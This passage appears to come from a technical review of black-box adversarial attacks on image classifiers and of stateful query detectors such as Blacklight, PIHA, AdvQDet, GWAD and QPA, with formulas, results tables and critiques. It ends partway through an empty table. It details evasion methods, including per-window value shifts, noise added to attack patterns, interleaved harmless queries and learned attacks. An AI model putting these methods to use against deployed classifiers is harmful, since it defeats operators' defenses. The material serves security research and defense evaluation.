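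Attackers have also adapted to defenses that alter the model's scores. *Dashed Line Defense* shows that adaptive attacks can bypass the leading defense of this kind that operators can add to an existing model, and proposes a replacement. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a related defense that chooses the returned probabilities to control the gradient an attacker would estimate. The paper reports much lower attack success rates, including for adaptive attacks, without a loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

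### A limit on detection

The experiments do not show whether better features or a better threshold could have worked. Hooda and colleagues looked for mathematical limits on the detection rate at a given false positive rate.

The paper's toy model, which rounds pixel values to whole numbers, favors the defender. It assumes that each harmless image comes from its own bell-shaped cluster and that the clusters are evenly spread. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to every value. Detection fails if any value rounds differently, but the paper's final formula uses the probability that every value moves by more than half a unit. The formula is still a valid bound, though very weak.

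For example, with β = 0.2, each value has about a 1.2 percent chance of moving that far. In an image with 3,072 values, at least one almost certainly will. The detection rate then cannot exceed the false positive rate, but under the paper's formula it could reach 100 percent.

A second theorem covers detectors that compare features by distance. It assumes that the feature extractor H never shrinks or stretches distances by more than fixed factors:

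K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Suppose the detector reports a collision when two sets of features are no more than τ apart. A noisy copy can then collide only if it lies within τ/K_L of the original. If M is the average distance between harmless images, a large enough τ would make many of them collide as well. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this into a maximum τ for a given false positive rate. Combining the two steps gives

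α_det ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α_fp).

The detection rate α_det therefore cannot exceed the chance that the attacker's noise δ is shorter than R. For an imaginary image with only two pixel values, this chance is 1 − exp(−R²/2β²). If harmless images are 1 apart on average, the limits are:

| Noise β | K_U/K_L | False positive rate | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
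| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9% | 39.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 86.6% |

Doubling the noise lowers the limit sharply, while raising the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.9 percent hardly increases it. The choice of features matters more. A large K_U/K_L allows features that change little under an attacker's noise but differ greatly between unrelated pictures. It doesn't guarantee such features, because the extractor might stretch distances in the directions an attacker uses.

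Hooda and colleagues estimated this ratio for Blacklight and PIHA by adding noise to ImageNet photographs and measuring how far the features moved. The results varied more for PIHA, which suggested a higher ratio, and PIHA also detected more noisy copies at the same false positive rate. But when Feng and colleagues tested OARS on ImageNet, five of the six attacks succeeded more often against PIHA than against Blacklight. HopSkipJump, for example, succeeded on 91 percent of images against PIHA and 50 percent against Blacklight.

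The theorem also gives only a weak limit for real images. When an image has a large number of values, d, random noise almost always has a length close to β√d. If unrelated CIFAR-10 images were 15 apart on average and K_U/K_L were 1, the limit would stay near 100 percent until β reached about 0.27. The theorem therefore cannot explain why noise of 0.01 was enough to beat Blacklight.

Its assumption about distances is also hard to meet. A continuous extractor that compresses an image into fewer numbers must give some different images identical features, so K_L is zero and the limit disappears. The 2019 encoder, which reduces 3,072 values to 256, has this problem. Blacklight and PIHA use hashes, which are not continuous, and Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that they could only estimate the ratio for these two defenses.

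A low detection rate also does not prove that an attack will succeed, because the larger noise that helps it avoid detection makes its gradient estimates worse. Hooda and colleagues measured this effect, but their theorem about it is wrong as stated. According to the theorem, an estimate made with very small noise almost certainly has about the same length as the true gradient. Under the paper's definitions, however, the estimate's length shrinks towards zero as the noise does.

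The limit applies to detectors that compare queries in pairs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing pairs is a weakness, because two harmless queries may happen to look alike and an adaptive attacker can keep every pair just beyond the threshold.

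## Other ways past hash-based detectors (2022 to 2026)

OARS works only if the attacker can see which queries the detector rejects. Other attacks get past Blacklight without searching for a safe distance. Most of them exploit its use of hashed windows. Moving a single pixel value into another bin changes the hash of every window that contains that pixel.

### One changed value in each window

Lee, Fang and Chang describe the most direct version in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. The attacker divides an image into consecutive blocks, each as long as one of Blacklight's windows, and shifts one random value in each block up or down by one bin width. On CIFAR-10, this changes one value in 20 by 50 brightness steps. Shifting a value by a full bin width puts it in a different bin wherever the bins begin, so the attacker doesn't need to know the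 secret salt.

Blacklight's windows start at every position, so most straddle two blocks, and some contain neither block's changed value. If a window starts a fraction t of the way through a block, the chance that it contains neither is t(1 − t), which averages one in six. About 83 percent of the windows therefore differ from those of the original image. Each query changes a new random set of values, so two altered queries share only about 3 percent of their windows. Too few hashes match for an altered query to collide with the original image or with another altered query.

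The attacker needs to know the bin width and the window length. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them by trial and error, which they expect to take much less probing than OARS. The estimate can be rough, since a shift of half a bin width still worked about 65 percent of the time.

They added this change to the Boundary attack's queries and report that the attack evaded Blacklight at the recommended settings, with the salt switched on. Their evidence is one example image, with no success rate, so it is hard to tell how often the new attack would work. When Li and colleagues tried a very similar change, the queries got past Blacklight but the attacks still failed. The two results may be compatible, because Boundary had tolerated noisy queries better than most attacks in Li's tests.

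### Intended and computed similarity

Lee and colleagues use the attack to illustrate a more general weakness. Properly measuring whether two queries are versions of the same picture would take too long, so the detector calculates a quicker approximation, and an attacker can look for images on which the approximation gives the wrong answer.

In the paper's notation, D is the intended distance between two images and D̃ is the distance that the detector computes. A pair of images x and x′ is an adversarial example against the similarity measure if

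D(x, x′) ≤ ε but D̃(x, x′) ≥ δ,

where ε is small and δ is large. The images are close by the intended measure, but the detector finds them far apart.

For detectors such as Blacklight, the paper defines D as the smallest distance between any window of one image and any window of the other. The one-value change leaves about a sixth of the windows untouched, so D is zero, although only about eight of the 50 hashes match. This definition is too loose to serve as a detector, because two unrelated photographs that both contain a strip of pure white would also have a D of zero.

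Changing 153 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 50 brightness steps each puts it about 2.4 from the original in ℓ2 distance, wherever those values are. If the values are all adjacent, only 172 of the 3,053 windows change, and Blacklight will almost certainly report a collision. If each block contains one of them, most of the windows change and Blacklight reports nothing. The raw-pixel detector from 2019, with its threshold of 5.069, would treat both images as close to the original.

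### Frequency mixup

An attacker can also change every window without knowing where the windows are, by spreading a faint pattern over the whole image. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, smooth ones to finely detailed ones. Changing the strength of one wave pattern alters almost every pixel slightly.

Xiu-Chuan Li and three colleagues (not the group that designed Blacklight) introduced an attack of this kind in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attack with Frequency Mixup* (2022). It mixes images by their frequency patterns instead of altering pixels independently. The attacker needs only labels and doesn't need to know the detector's settings.

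By a rough calculation, the pattern can be very faint. Because of the salt, a value that moves by one brightness step has about a 2.4 percent chance of changing bins. A wave that moves values by at most one step would therefore change about half of the 50-value windows that Blacklight uses on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where the windows are shorter, the wave would have to be a little more than twice as strong.

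The evidence on whether the attack works is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite it as having bypassed Blacklight, but in their tests Blacklight caught most of its queries. They added frequency mixup to HopSkipJump and took the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks. At its default settings, Blacklight flagged 87 percent of these queries on CIFAR-10 and 91 percent on ImageNet, compared with 100 and 98 percent for ordinary HopSkipJump. With the narrower bins that prevented false alarms, it flagged 66 and 57 percent, about the same as the 68 and 50 percent for ordinary HopSkipJump.

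An attack can lose most of its queries and still succeed, so these detection rates don't rule out the earlier result. If 13 percent of queries get an answer, an attacker who can replace the rest must send about eight times as many queries. But the test covered only the start of each attack and did not measure whether any attack produced an adversarial example.

The 2022 paper also proposed a detector that works without comparing images. It flags accounts that send many queries for which the model gives its two most likely classes almost equal probabilities, since attackers often work near the decision boundary. Lee and colleagues object that an attacker who has reached the boundary is already close to success and could continue from another account.

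### Looking for a region instead of one image

Most attacks look for a single adversarial image by making small changes to earlier queries. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, look for a whole region in which random images are likely to fool the classifier. The attacker chooses a center x′ and a type of random noise u, and wants

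P(f(x′ + u) ≠ y) ≥ p.

The default value of p is 10 percent, so at least one in ten images from the region should get a wrong label.

To test a center, the attacker sends 50 noisy copies of it and counts the wrong labels. They then calculate a lower limit on the true probability of a wrong label, to allow for chance. For example, if ten of the 50 labels are wrong, the attacker can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the probability is above 10 percent.

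Hong and colleagues give two ways to find a first center. In one, the attacker changes the image until a local neural network's features for it are very different from the original's. The attacker then tests the result on the target and allows a larger change if it fails. In the other, the attacker starts from a random image that the target misclassifies and uses binary search to move towards the original, testing each midpoint with a batch of noisy copies.

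The attacker then moves the center closer to the original. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and p_adv is the lower limit from the last test, the guarantee still holds after a move δ as long as

‖δ‖₂ ≤ σ[Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − Φ⁻¹(p)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At the default noise of 0.025, a center with a lower limit of 50 percent can move by only 0.025 × 1.28 ≈ 0.032 before the attacker has to test it again. Ten times as much noise would allow a move ten times as long, but the finished images would be much noisier.

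The attacker can use an image from the final region without first testing it on the target, so it won't be in the detector's query store, and the attacker can generate as many versions as they like.

The table shows some results against Blacklight on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 1,000 queries per image. The classifier's normal accuracy was 67.9 percent. Each attack could continue after detection, and a run counts as detected if Blacklight flagged at least one query.

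| Attack | Runs detected | Queries flagged | Accuracy under attack | Average queries | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (ℓ∞) | 100% | 17.3% | 7.0% | 337 | 8.3 |
| Square (ℓ∞) | 100% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 14 | 25.5 |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 100% | 93.4% | 11.4% | 255 | 22.2 |
| Certifiable, own network | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 148 | 13.7 |
| Certifiable, binary search | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 603 | 33.1 |

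Blacklight missed these queries because each one had fresh noise in every value. With noise of 0.025, two copies of the same image differ by about seven brightness steps per value on average. If the changes are independent, only about one in 10,000 of the 50-value windows stays the same. The 0.025 noise level is five times the level that had already let NES past Blacklight on ImageNet. The mathematical guarantee covers only how often the images fool the classifier, so the attacker still has to choose enough noise to avoid detection.

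The version that uses the attacker's own network looks much better than the binary-search version, but it had an advantage because that network was trained on ImageNet, like the target, and had a similar structure. This version averaged 148 queries, or about three batches, so most of the computation took place on the attacker's computer, much as in a transfer attack. The binary-search version needs no such network, but its average ℓ2 distance of 33.1 is well above the 19.4 that corresponds to the usual ImageNet limit of 0.05 per value.

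Lee and colleagues argue that finding the region requires repeatedly querying similar images, which a stateful detector would probably flag. Blacklight did not flag them, but a detector with a better similarity measure might. On CIFAR-10, two noisy copies of the same center are only about 2.0 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a raw-pixel detector should catch them easily.

Hong and colleagues also consider a defender who knows the type of noise and tries to remove it. They expect this to fail because the center would be hard to estimate. But a defender who had all 50 copies could estimate it fairly easily by averaging them, which would cancel most of the noise. Working out which queries belong together is harder, particularly when they arrive among thousands of unrelated images.

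### Adding noise to a very short attack

An attack that needs only a few dozen queries gives the detector fewer chances to find a match. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which uses only predicted labels. It searches for a pattern d that assigns each pixel value +1 to raise it or −1 to lower it. Every value changes by the same amount, r.

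The attacker creates the first pattern without any queries. They divide the image into small blocks, measure how much each frequency varies from block to block, and add random noise in the same proportions. The signs of the noise form the first pattern. The idea is that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the image. The attacker then reverses the signs of groups of values and keeps each reversal that lets the altered image fool the classifier with a smaller r.

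To get past Blacklight, Liu and colleagues add random noise ξ to the pattern and send

x + r · clip(d + ξ, −1, 1).

Clipping stops any value from moving by more than r. If the noise would increase a change, the value still moves by r, but if the noise opposes the change, the value moves by less or in the other direction. About half of the values therefore get a new random change in each query, which is enough to move at least one value in most windows into a different bin. The attacker has to choose a suitable amount of noise but doesn't need to know the salt or see any rejections.

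The test used ImageNet photographs, a limit of 100 queries, and Blacklight's usual settings for that dataset (windows of 50 values and a threshold of 25 matching hashes). Any attack that Blacklight detected counted as a failure. One version of the attack used a fixed block size, and the other chose the block size for each image.

| Version | Success without noise | Detected without noise | Success with noise | Detected with noise |
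|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks | 22% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| Blocks chosen per image | 24.5% | 76.5% | 43% | 0% |

Blacklight detected at least 95 percent of the runs of each competing attack, usually within about ten queries. Even without noise, some DPAttack runs finished before Blacklight detected them. With noise hiding the queries, the success rates were only slightly below the 44.5 and 48 percent that Liu and colleagues measured on the same classifier with no detector.

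Most of the remaining failures are due to the low query limit. Without a detector, the attack succeeded on about 90 percent of images when it could send 1,000 queries. A longer test against Blacklight would show whether the noisy version could do as well, or whether the noise would interfere with later, finer adjustments.

Liu and colleagues also compared DPAttack with the binary-search version of the certifiable attack. Both succeeded on every image without detection, but DPAttack needed an average of 16 queries, compared with 603 for the certifiable attack. The average ℓ2 distance in that test was 31.3, equivalent to changing every value by about 0.08, so the attacker could make much larger changes than the usual budget of 0.05 allows. The certifiable attack that uses its own network made much smaller changes than either, but the comparison did not include it.

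### Learning how to attack

The attacks described so far require someone to choose the right change or amount of noise. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (earlier titled *Adversarial Markov Games*) uses reinforcement learning to make this choice. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and it learns by trial and error which actions earn higher rewards.

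Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues trained agents to control two label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and BAGS. BAGS is a version of the Boundary attack that uses smooth noise and concentrates on pixels where the starting image differs from the original.

- **State:** eight numbers that summarize the attack so far, including how many queries it has used, how far the current image is from the original, and how often recent queries have succeeded.
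- **Action:** for HopSkipJump, the size of the noise, the number of noisy copies and the length of the step. For BAGS, the two step sizes and how strongly to favor smooth noise and differing pixels. Against stronger defenses, the agent also chooses how often and how much to rotate, crop, brighten or otherwise transform the queries.
- **Reward:** mainly a measure of how much closer the image has moved to the original.

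One of the rewards for BAGS is n / (g(x + 1)), where n is the reduction in distance, g is the starting distance, and x is the number of queries it took. If the starting distance is 20, moving 1 closer earns 0.01 after four queries but only 0.001 after 49.

The paper's theory uses a different reward, which counts the queries that the defense fails to flag. An agent trained only on that reward could score well by sending unrelated photographs, without ever finding an adversarial example. Rewarding progress avoids this problem, and the agent still learns to evade detection because a query that gets a false answer usually doesn't help it make progress.

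Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested the trained agents on 100 new pairs of CIFAR-10 images. Each attack targeted a particular wrong label, could use up to 5,000 queries, and succeeded if the final image was within an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original. The starting images were 20 away on average.

| Setting | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| No detector, standard attack | 5% | 100% |
| No detector, learned attack | 100% | 100% |
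| Blacklight, standard attack | 0% | 15% |
| Blacklight, OARS | 1% | 50% |
| Blacklight, learned attack | 98% | 78% |

Much of the large improvement over OARS for BAGS comes from better tuning. Standard BAGS rarely succeeded even without a detector, whereas the learned version always did. HopSkipJump gives a fairer comparison because it already worked well. Learning raised its success rate against Blacklight from 50 percent with OARS to 78 percent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two rates were 46 and 52 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

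OARS was also at a disadvantage in these tests because the defense hid its rejections. OARS had to treat every answer other than the desired label as a rejection, and many of those answers were real classifications, which makes it harder to find a safe distance. With visible rejections and a limit of 100,000 queries, Feng and colleagues had reached 82 to 86 percent success with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. The comparison therefore favors the learned attack mainly where the service hides its rejections.

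The attacker also has to train the agent on many practice attacks, which don't count toward the limit of 5,000 queries per attack. An attacker with a copy of the defense can practice on it without alerting the operator. Practicing on the real service would use many more queries, though the attacker could then reuse the agent for any number of images.

### A defense that also learns

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also built a defense that learns. It encodes each query with a neural network and treats the query as hostile if its encoding is within a certain radius of the last query it judged hostile. It answers hostile queries with the second most likely label instead of rejecting them. A second agent adjusts the radius for each query. This agent receives a reward for catching attack queries and a penalty for giving harmless users false answers.

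With a fixed radius, this defense did little to stop the learned attacks, which succeeded 93 percent of the time with BAGS and 85 percent with HopSkipJump. Once the defense could adjust its radius, the standard attacks failed completely on CIFAR-10. A new attack agent trained against the finished defense succeeded 30 percent of the time with BAGS and 2 percent with HopSkipJump, even though it could also transform its queries. When the attacker and the defense learned at the same time, the attacker succeeded at most 5 percent of the time with BAGS and 23 percent with HopSkipJump. The defense did somewhat worse on MNIST, where a newly trained attack agent succeeded 39 percent of the time with BAGS and 36 percent with HopSkipJump.

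The defense worked best against attacks it had trained on. A version trained on other attacks still let HopSkipJump with OARS succeed half the time on CIFAR-10, no better than Blacklight. Training it against OARS reduced the attack's success rate to 5 percent. An operator may not know which attack to prepare for, and an attacker can change methods after training ends.

Even with no attack under way, the defense lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7 percent to between 90.5 and 91.0 percent. At a million harmless queries a day, that would mean roughly 7,000 to 12,000 more wrong labels.

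## Three detectors that resisted OARS (2024 and 2025)

OARS depends on finding a distance at which queries stop colliding. Three later detectors, AdvQDet, GWAD and QPA, aim to leave the attacker no such distance. Ali, Azad and colleagues later broke all three. Their paper, *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, states that the original papers all claim a zero success rate for OARS, but only *AdvQDet* reports zero in every test. One OARS attack succeeded 5 percent of the time against GWAD, and the average success rate against QPA was about 4 percent. GWAD and QPA still resisted OARS far better than Blacklight and PIHA did.

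### AdvQDet: a stronger encoder

AdvQDet works much like the 2019 detector, but has a more powerful encoder and one query store for all users. The encoder comes from CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The encoder turns each image into 512 numbers. AdvQDet compares encodings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. A collision occurs when a new query's similarity to any stored query exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.9 for larger ones. These thresholds correspond to angles of about 18 and 26 degrees.

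AdvQDet's designers adapted CLIP with a method they call adversarial contrastive prompt tuning. CLIP cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a token, which is a list of numbers. The designers added 20 extra tokens and trained only those, using photographs from ImageNet. For each photograph, they made two randomly altered versions, then used a white-box attack to change each version by up to eight brightness steps per pixel value. Training pulled the encodings of the two versions together, and did the same for the two attacked versions. For versions i and j of one photograph, the loss is

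ℓ = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, the sum covers the other images in the training batch (including j), and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch also contains two unrelated images, whose similarities to i are 0.5 and 0.3. The loss is about 0.02 if i and j have a similarity of 0.9, and about 0.76 if their similarity is 0.5.

When AdvQDet finds a collision, it returns the prediction it gave for the closest stored query. This avoids the errors that random labels create and gives an attacker almost no useful information. If 50 noisy copies all get the score of the original image, the scores no longer depend on the noise, so the gradient estimate is meaningless.

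The designers tested AdvQDet on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, German traffic signs, flowers and pets, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries per image. They used the six usual attacks and a seventh, ZOO, which also estimates gradients from scores. No attack succeeded on any image. AdvQDet first detected an attack after 2.66 queries on average, compared with 27 for Blacklight and 51 for PIHA. Most attacks begin by sending the unaltered image, so AdvQDet usually caught the first or second altered copy. Blacklight's average is high mainly because the Boundary attack sent more than 200 queries on the larger images before Blacklight first detected it.

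The designers did not measure a false positive rate. They argue from a simplified model that natural images are spread out enough for a good encoder to tell them apart. They also expect that returning stored predictions will limit the harm from false positives. It does when the two similar images belong to the same class, but a false positive is more serious when a driver-assistance system receives the prediction for a different speed limit sign.

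Storing the encodings of a hundred queries from each of a million users takes a manageable 191 gigabytes, or half that at lower numerical precision. Comparing one query with a million stored encodings took 8.3 milliseconds on a graphics card, or 2.6 at the lower precision. A direct search through all 100 million would take a hundred times as long, so a large service would need a faster, approximate search.

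### GWAD: the angles between successive changes

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced GWAD, short for Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection. It does not measure how close two queries are. Instead, it looks at how the queries change from one to the next. For three successive queries, GWAD calculates two changes and the cosine of the angle between them, which Park and colleagues call delta similarity:

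δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁

DS = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ ‖δᵢ‖)

This produces a recognisable number when an attacker estimates a gradient. Suppose HopSkipJump sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where each u is random noise of length L. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In an image with thousands of values, random noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so the product of the two changes is about −L². Each change has a length of about √2 L, which gives

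DS ≈ −L² / 2L² = −0.5.

The version of NES in these tests sends each noise vector twice, first added to the image and then subtracted from it. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that the same kind of calculation gives −0.7071. L cancels out in both cases, so making the noise larger does not change the angle.

Harmless CIFAR-10 images also have an average delta similarity of about −0.5, as expected for any sequence of unrelated pictures, but their values vary much more. The standard deviation is about 0.38 for harmless images and, by a rough calculation, about 0.02 for HopSkipJump's noisy copies. GWAD therefore needs a series of values to recognise an attack.

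Park and colleagues' detector sorts the last 256 values into a histogram with 201 bins, which a small neural network classifies as harmless or as one of six attacks. They trained the network on 9,000 histograms from those attacks. For the harmless class, they used random numbers from four normal distributions instead of real images.

The six attacks were NES, Boundary, HopSkipJump, SimBA, Sign-Opt and Sign-Flip. All were untargeted and had an ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the original image's ℓ2 norm. Park and colleagues took histograms at 500 random points in each attack, and GWAD classified at least 99.4 percent of these histograms as attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it also detected every sample from QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 attacks also worked on ImageNet, because the angles depend much more on the attack algorithm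 than on the images.

GWAD's false positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and on street scenes filmed from a car, 0.03 percent on ImageNet, 1.29 percent on aerial night-time images, and 17.99 percent on nearly identical film frames. Blacklight and PIHA had higher rates on the film frames, at about 25 and 26 percent.

Park and colleagues did not report the average number of queries before the first detection. Filling a histogram with 256 values takes 258 queries, which is more than some complete attacks need. With a histogram of only 16 values, which takes 18 queries to fill, GWAD still detected all samples from HopSkipJump and 99.4 percent from Sign-Flip, although it identified the type of attack less reliably. The supplement does not include false positive rates for the shorter histograms.

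### Harmless images between attack queries

An attacker can disturb GWAD's histogram by mixing harmless images into the attack. Detection stayed at 100 percent up to 1.5 harmless images per attack query and fell to about 80 percent at two. The extra images also increased the number of queries Sign-Opt needed, from 2,221 with none to 7,095 with 2.5 per attack query.

GWAD detected almost nothing when Park and colleagues sent 100 harmless images for every ten attack queries. Each run of ten attack queries contains only eight sets of three consecutive queries, so about 19 of the histogram's 256 values come entirely from the attack.

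Their repair, GWAD+, filters out unrelated images before calculating the angles. It shrinks each query to 32 × 32 pixels, keeps only the outlines, compares them with the outlines of the last 100 queries, and passes the query to GWAD only if it resembles a recent one. This restored detection to more than 99 percent, even with ten harmless images per attack query.

However, GWAD+ brings back the kind of similarity check that GWAD was meant to avoid. An attacker might be able to change the outlines enough to get past this filter. The published OARS tests used GWAD without the filter, so they do not show whether OARS could get past it.

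The filter could also help when queries from different sources arrive together. GWAD's angles are meaningful only if successive queries belong to the same sequence, and an attacker can break up that sequence by alternating between two images. Park and colleagues extended the filter to sort similar queries into separate channels, each with its own histogram. In a preliminary test, this version detected an attack on two images with over 99 percent accuracy.

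### QPA: a graph of related queries

*Query Provenance Analysis* introduced QPA, which looks for groups of related queries even if no two are similar enough to count as a collision under the older detectors. It uses PIHA's features for colour images and Blacklight's for handwritten digits. It measures the similarity between two queries as the share of hashes they have in common.

QPA begins with about 1,000 harmless images, which it treats as unconnected points in a graph. It sets the minimum similarity for a link at the 90th percentile of the similarities among these images. QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier query if their similarity exceeds that minimum. Each query can add at most one link, so an attack's queries form a tree, with clusters of noisy copies around successive versions of the image.

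QPA then gives each connected group an anomaly score, which is the sum of the similarities on its links:

score = Σ similarity(link)

For example, suppose PIHA rejects queries with a similarity above 0.8, and an attacker keeps each query at 0.5. PIHA would reject none of them, but after 41 queries QPA would have a group with 40 links and a score of 20. Two almost identical holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.95 would score only 0.95.

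To find suspicious groups, QPA applies Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers. It measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the average and compares the result with a critical value. QPA repeats the test until no outliers remain. A graph neural network then examines the outlier groups with more than 15 queries, using both the similarities and the pattern of links. If the network classifies a group as an attack, QPA rejects its queries. Without this second check, the average false positive rate in tests with HopSkipJump rose from zero to 5.3 percent.

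QPA keeps the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and moves the rest to disk, which makes it faster than Blacklight and PIHA. It clears both the memory and the disk every 24 hours.

QPA's designers tested it against the six usual attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and face portraits, with 100 images per test. To imitate real traffic, they made only one query in 100 part of an attack. QPA flagged 96 percent of attack queries on average, with a false positive rate of 0.04 percent. On video frames of faces, the false positive rate was 0.23 percent, compared with 32 percent for Blacklight and 24 percent for PIHA. But QPA first detected an attack after 20.2 queries on average, later than AdvQDet, partly because it does not classify a group until it has more than 15 queries.

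The graph network had also trained on examples from each attack algorithm, so the tests show less about how well QPA would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

### Why OARS finds no safe distance

The AdvQDet and QPA papers test their detectors against all six OARS attacks. Park and colleagues ran four against GWAD, using the original OARS code. The table shows the success rates on the two image sets used most often.

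| Attack with OARS | AdvQDet, CIFAR-10 | AdvQDet, ImageNet | GWAD, CIFAR-10 | QPA, CIFAR-10 | QPA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| SurFree | 0% | 0% | – | 6% | 0% |
| Boundary | 0% | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |

On handwritten digits and face portraits, success rates against QPA ranged from 0 to 10 percent. In the same paper's tests, OARS succeeded on average 78 percent of the time against Blacklight and 88 percent against PIHA.

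OARS needs some of its trial queries to get past the detector. If a detector rejects every noisy copy, the search for NES's noise size on CIFAR-10 keeps moving up to its limit of 0.5 without finding a setting that works. Resampling does not help, because each replacement collides too. The attacker gets no new answers and cannot estimate a gradient.

AdvQDet comes closest to this extreme. In its designers' tests, it first detected OARS attacks after 2.94 queries on average. Its encoder matches copies despite small changes, so OARS has to add a lot of noise. Very noisy copies may then match one another because they all look like noise.

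Ali and colleagues measured what happened after the first detection. They ran Square with OARS on 200 ImageNet photographs, with 700 queries for each. The attack never succeeded, and AdvQDet flagged 99.57 percent of the queries. Only the first three of the 700 got through, and OARS used those to work out how many squares to change at once. Early detection does not stop an attack if later queries can still pass. In AdvQDet's tests, Blacklight first detected HopSkipJump with OARS after about seven queries, but the attack still succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

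GWAD, by contrast, stops OARS because the angles it measures do not depend on the noise size, which the attacker tries to increase. Park and colleagues tested NES with OARS at four noise levels from 0.001 to 0.05. At the highest level, the attack succeeded on 97.5 percent of images against Blacklight and 84.5 percent against PIHA. GWAD detected every attack at all four levels. Square was the only OARS attack that ever beat GWAD, possibly because it changes blocks of pixels and so produces different angles from the attacks in GWAD's training data.

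An attacker can get individual queries past QPA at first but cannot keep them from forming a group. In one test on ImageNet, NES with OARS stopped after 614 queries because it could find no usable direction. None of those queries was similar enough to an earlier one to cross the single-match threshold, but together they raised the group's score until QPA detected the attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* attributes the two highest success rates on CIFAR-10, for Square and QEBA, to runs that finished within ten queries, before QPA had a large enough group to classify.

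### What the original tests left out

Each group tested its detector mainly against existing attacks. Ali and colleagues identify several gaps, including other norms, repeated attempts and attacks designed for the new detector.

The choice of norm can change how quickly an attack finishes. QPA's tests used the ℓ2 version of every attack except NES, GWAD's used ℓ2 throughout, and AdvQDet's used ℓ∞. With no detector, the ℓ2 version of Square in QPA's tests needed 390 queries on CIFAR-10, while the ℓ∞ version in AdvQDet's tests needed only 17, apparently against the same classifier. QPA first detected Square after 18 queries, so many ℓ∞ Square attacks could finish before QPA detected them.

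None of the three groups tested random restarts, in which the attacker waits for the store to clear and tries again from a new random seed. An attack that fails with one sequence of changes may succeed with another. In the supplement to *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Ali and colleagues report that four restarts still gave Square with OARS no success against AdvQDet but raised its success rate against QPA from 4 to 7 percent. If each attempt had an independent 4 percent chance on every image, five attempts would have succeeded on about 18 percent of images. Restarts therefore helped, but mostly on images that were already easier to attack.

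The designers did try some attacks tailored to their own detectors. Besides adding harmless images, Park and colleagues varied the size of the noise from one query to the next, which changes the angles, but GWAD still detected more than 99 percent of the samples. Park and colleagues also shifted the average of the noise away from zero, and GWAD detected every attack until the shift reached about a quarter of the image's pixel range. With a slightly larger shift, and ignoring detection, the success rate of NES fell to 10 percent, but HopSkipJump still succeeded 62 percent of the time.

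AdvQDet tested an attacker with full access to CLIP, and then to the tuned encoder too. After each step of the black-box attack, the attacker took ten white-box steps to make the new query's encoding less similar to earlier ones. AdvQDet still detected the attacks within five queries, and attacks on the tuned encoder took roughly 100 times as many queries to converge. These tests are demanding, but they concentrate on the kind of small pixel changes that the encoder was trained to ignore. An attacker could also change large parts of the picture during the search, as long as the finished image stayed within the perturbation budget.

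The QPA paper tested query blinding, which had an average success rate of 0.29 percent, and mixtures of several attacks at once. It did not test an attack built specifically to split its queries into small, unconnected groups. The paper argues that spreading queries out would make existing attacks less successful, which is true but does not rule out a new attack designed to work that way.

### QPA's 333-day estimate

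Because QPA clears its graph every day, an attacker can stop when it rejects a query and continue after the next reset. *Query Provenance Analysis* estimates that this would take an average of 333 days per image. The calculation divides the average number of queries in an attack by the average number before the first detection:

6,721 / 20.2 ≈ 333 days.

The first figure averages 24 combinations of attack and image set, and a few very slow attacks dominate it. The six attacks on handwritten digits account for more than half of the total. NES on those digits needed 49,570 queries by itself and succeeded on only 40 percent of images. Dividing the queries for each combination by its own detection time gives a very wide range:

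| Attack and images | Goal | Queries | Queries before detection | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
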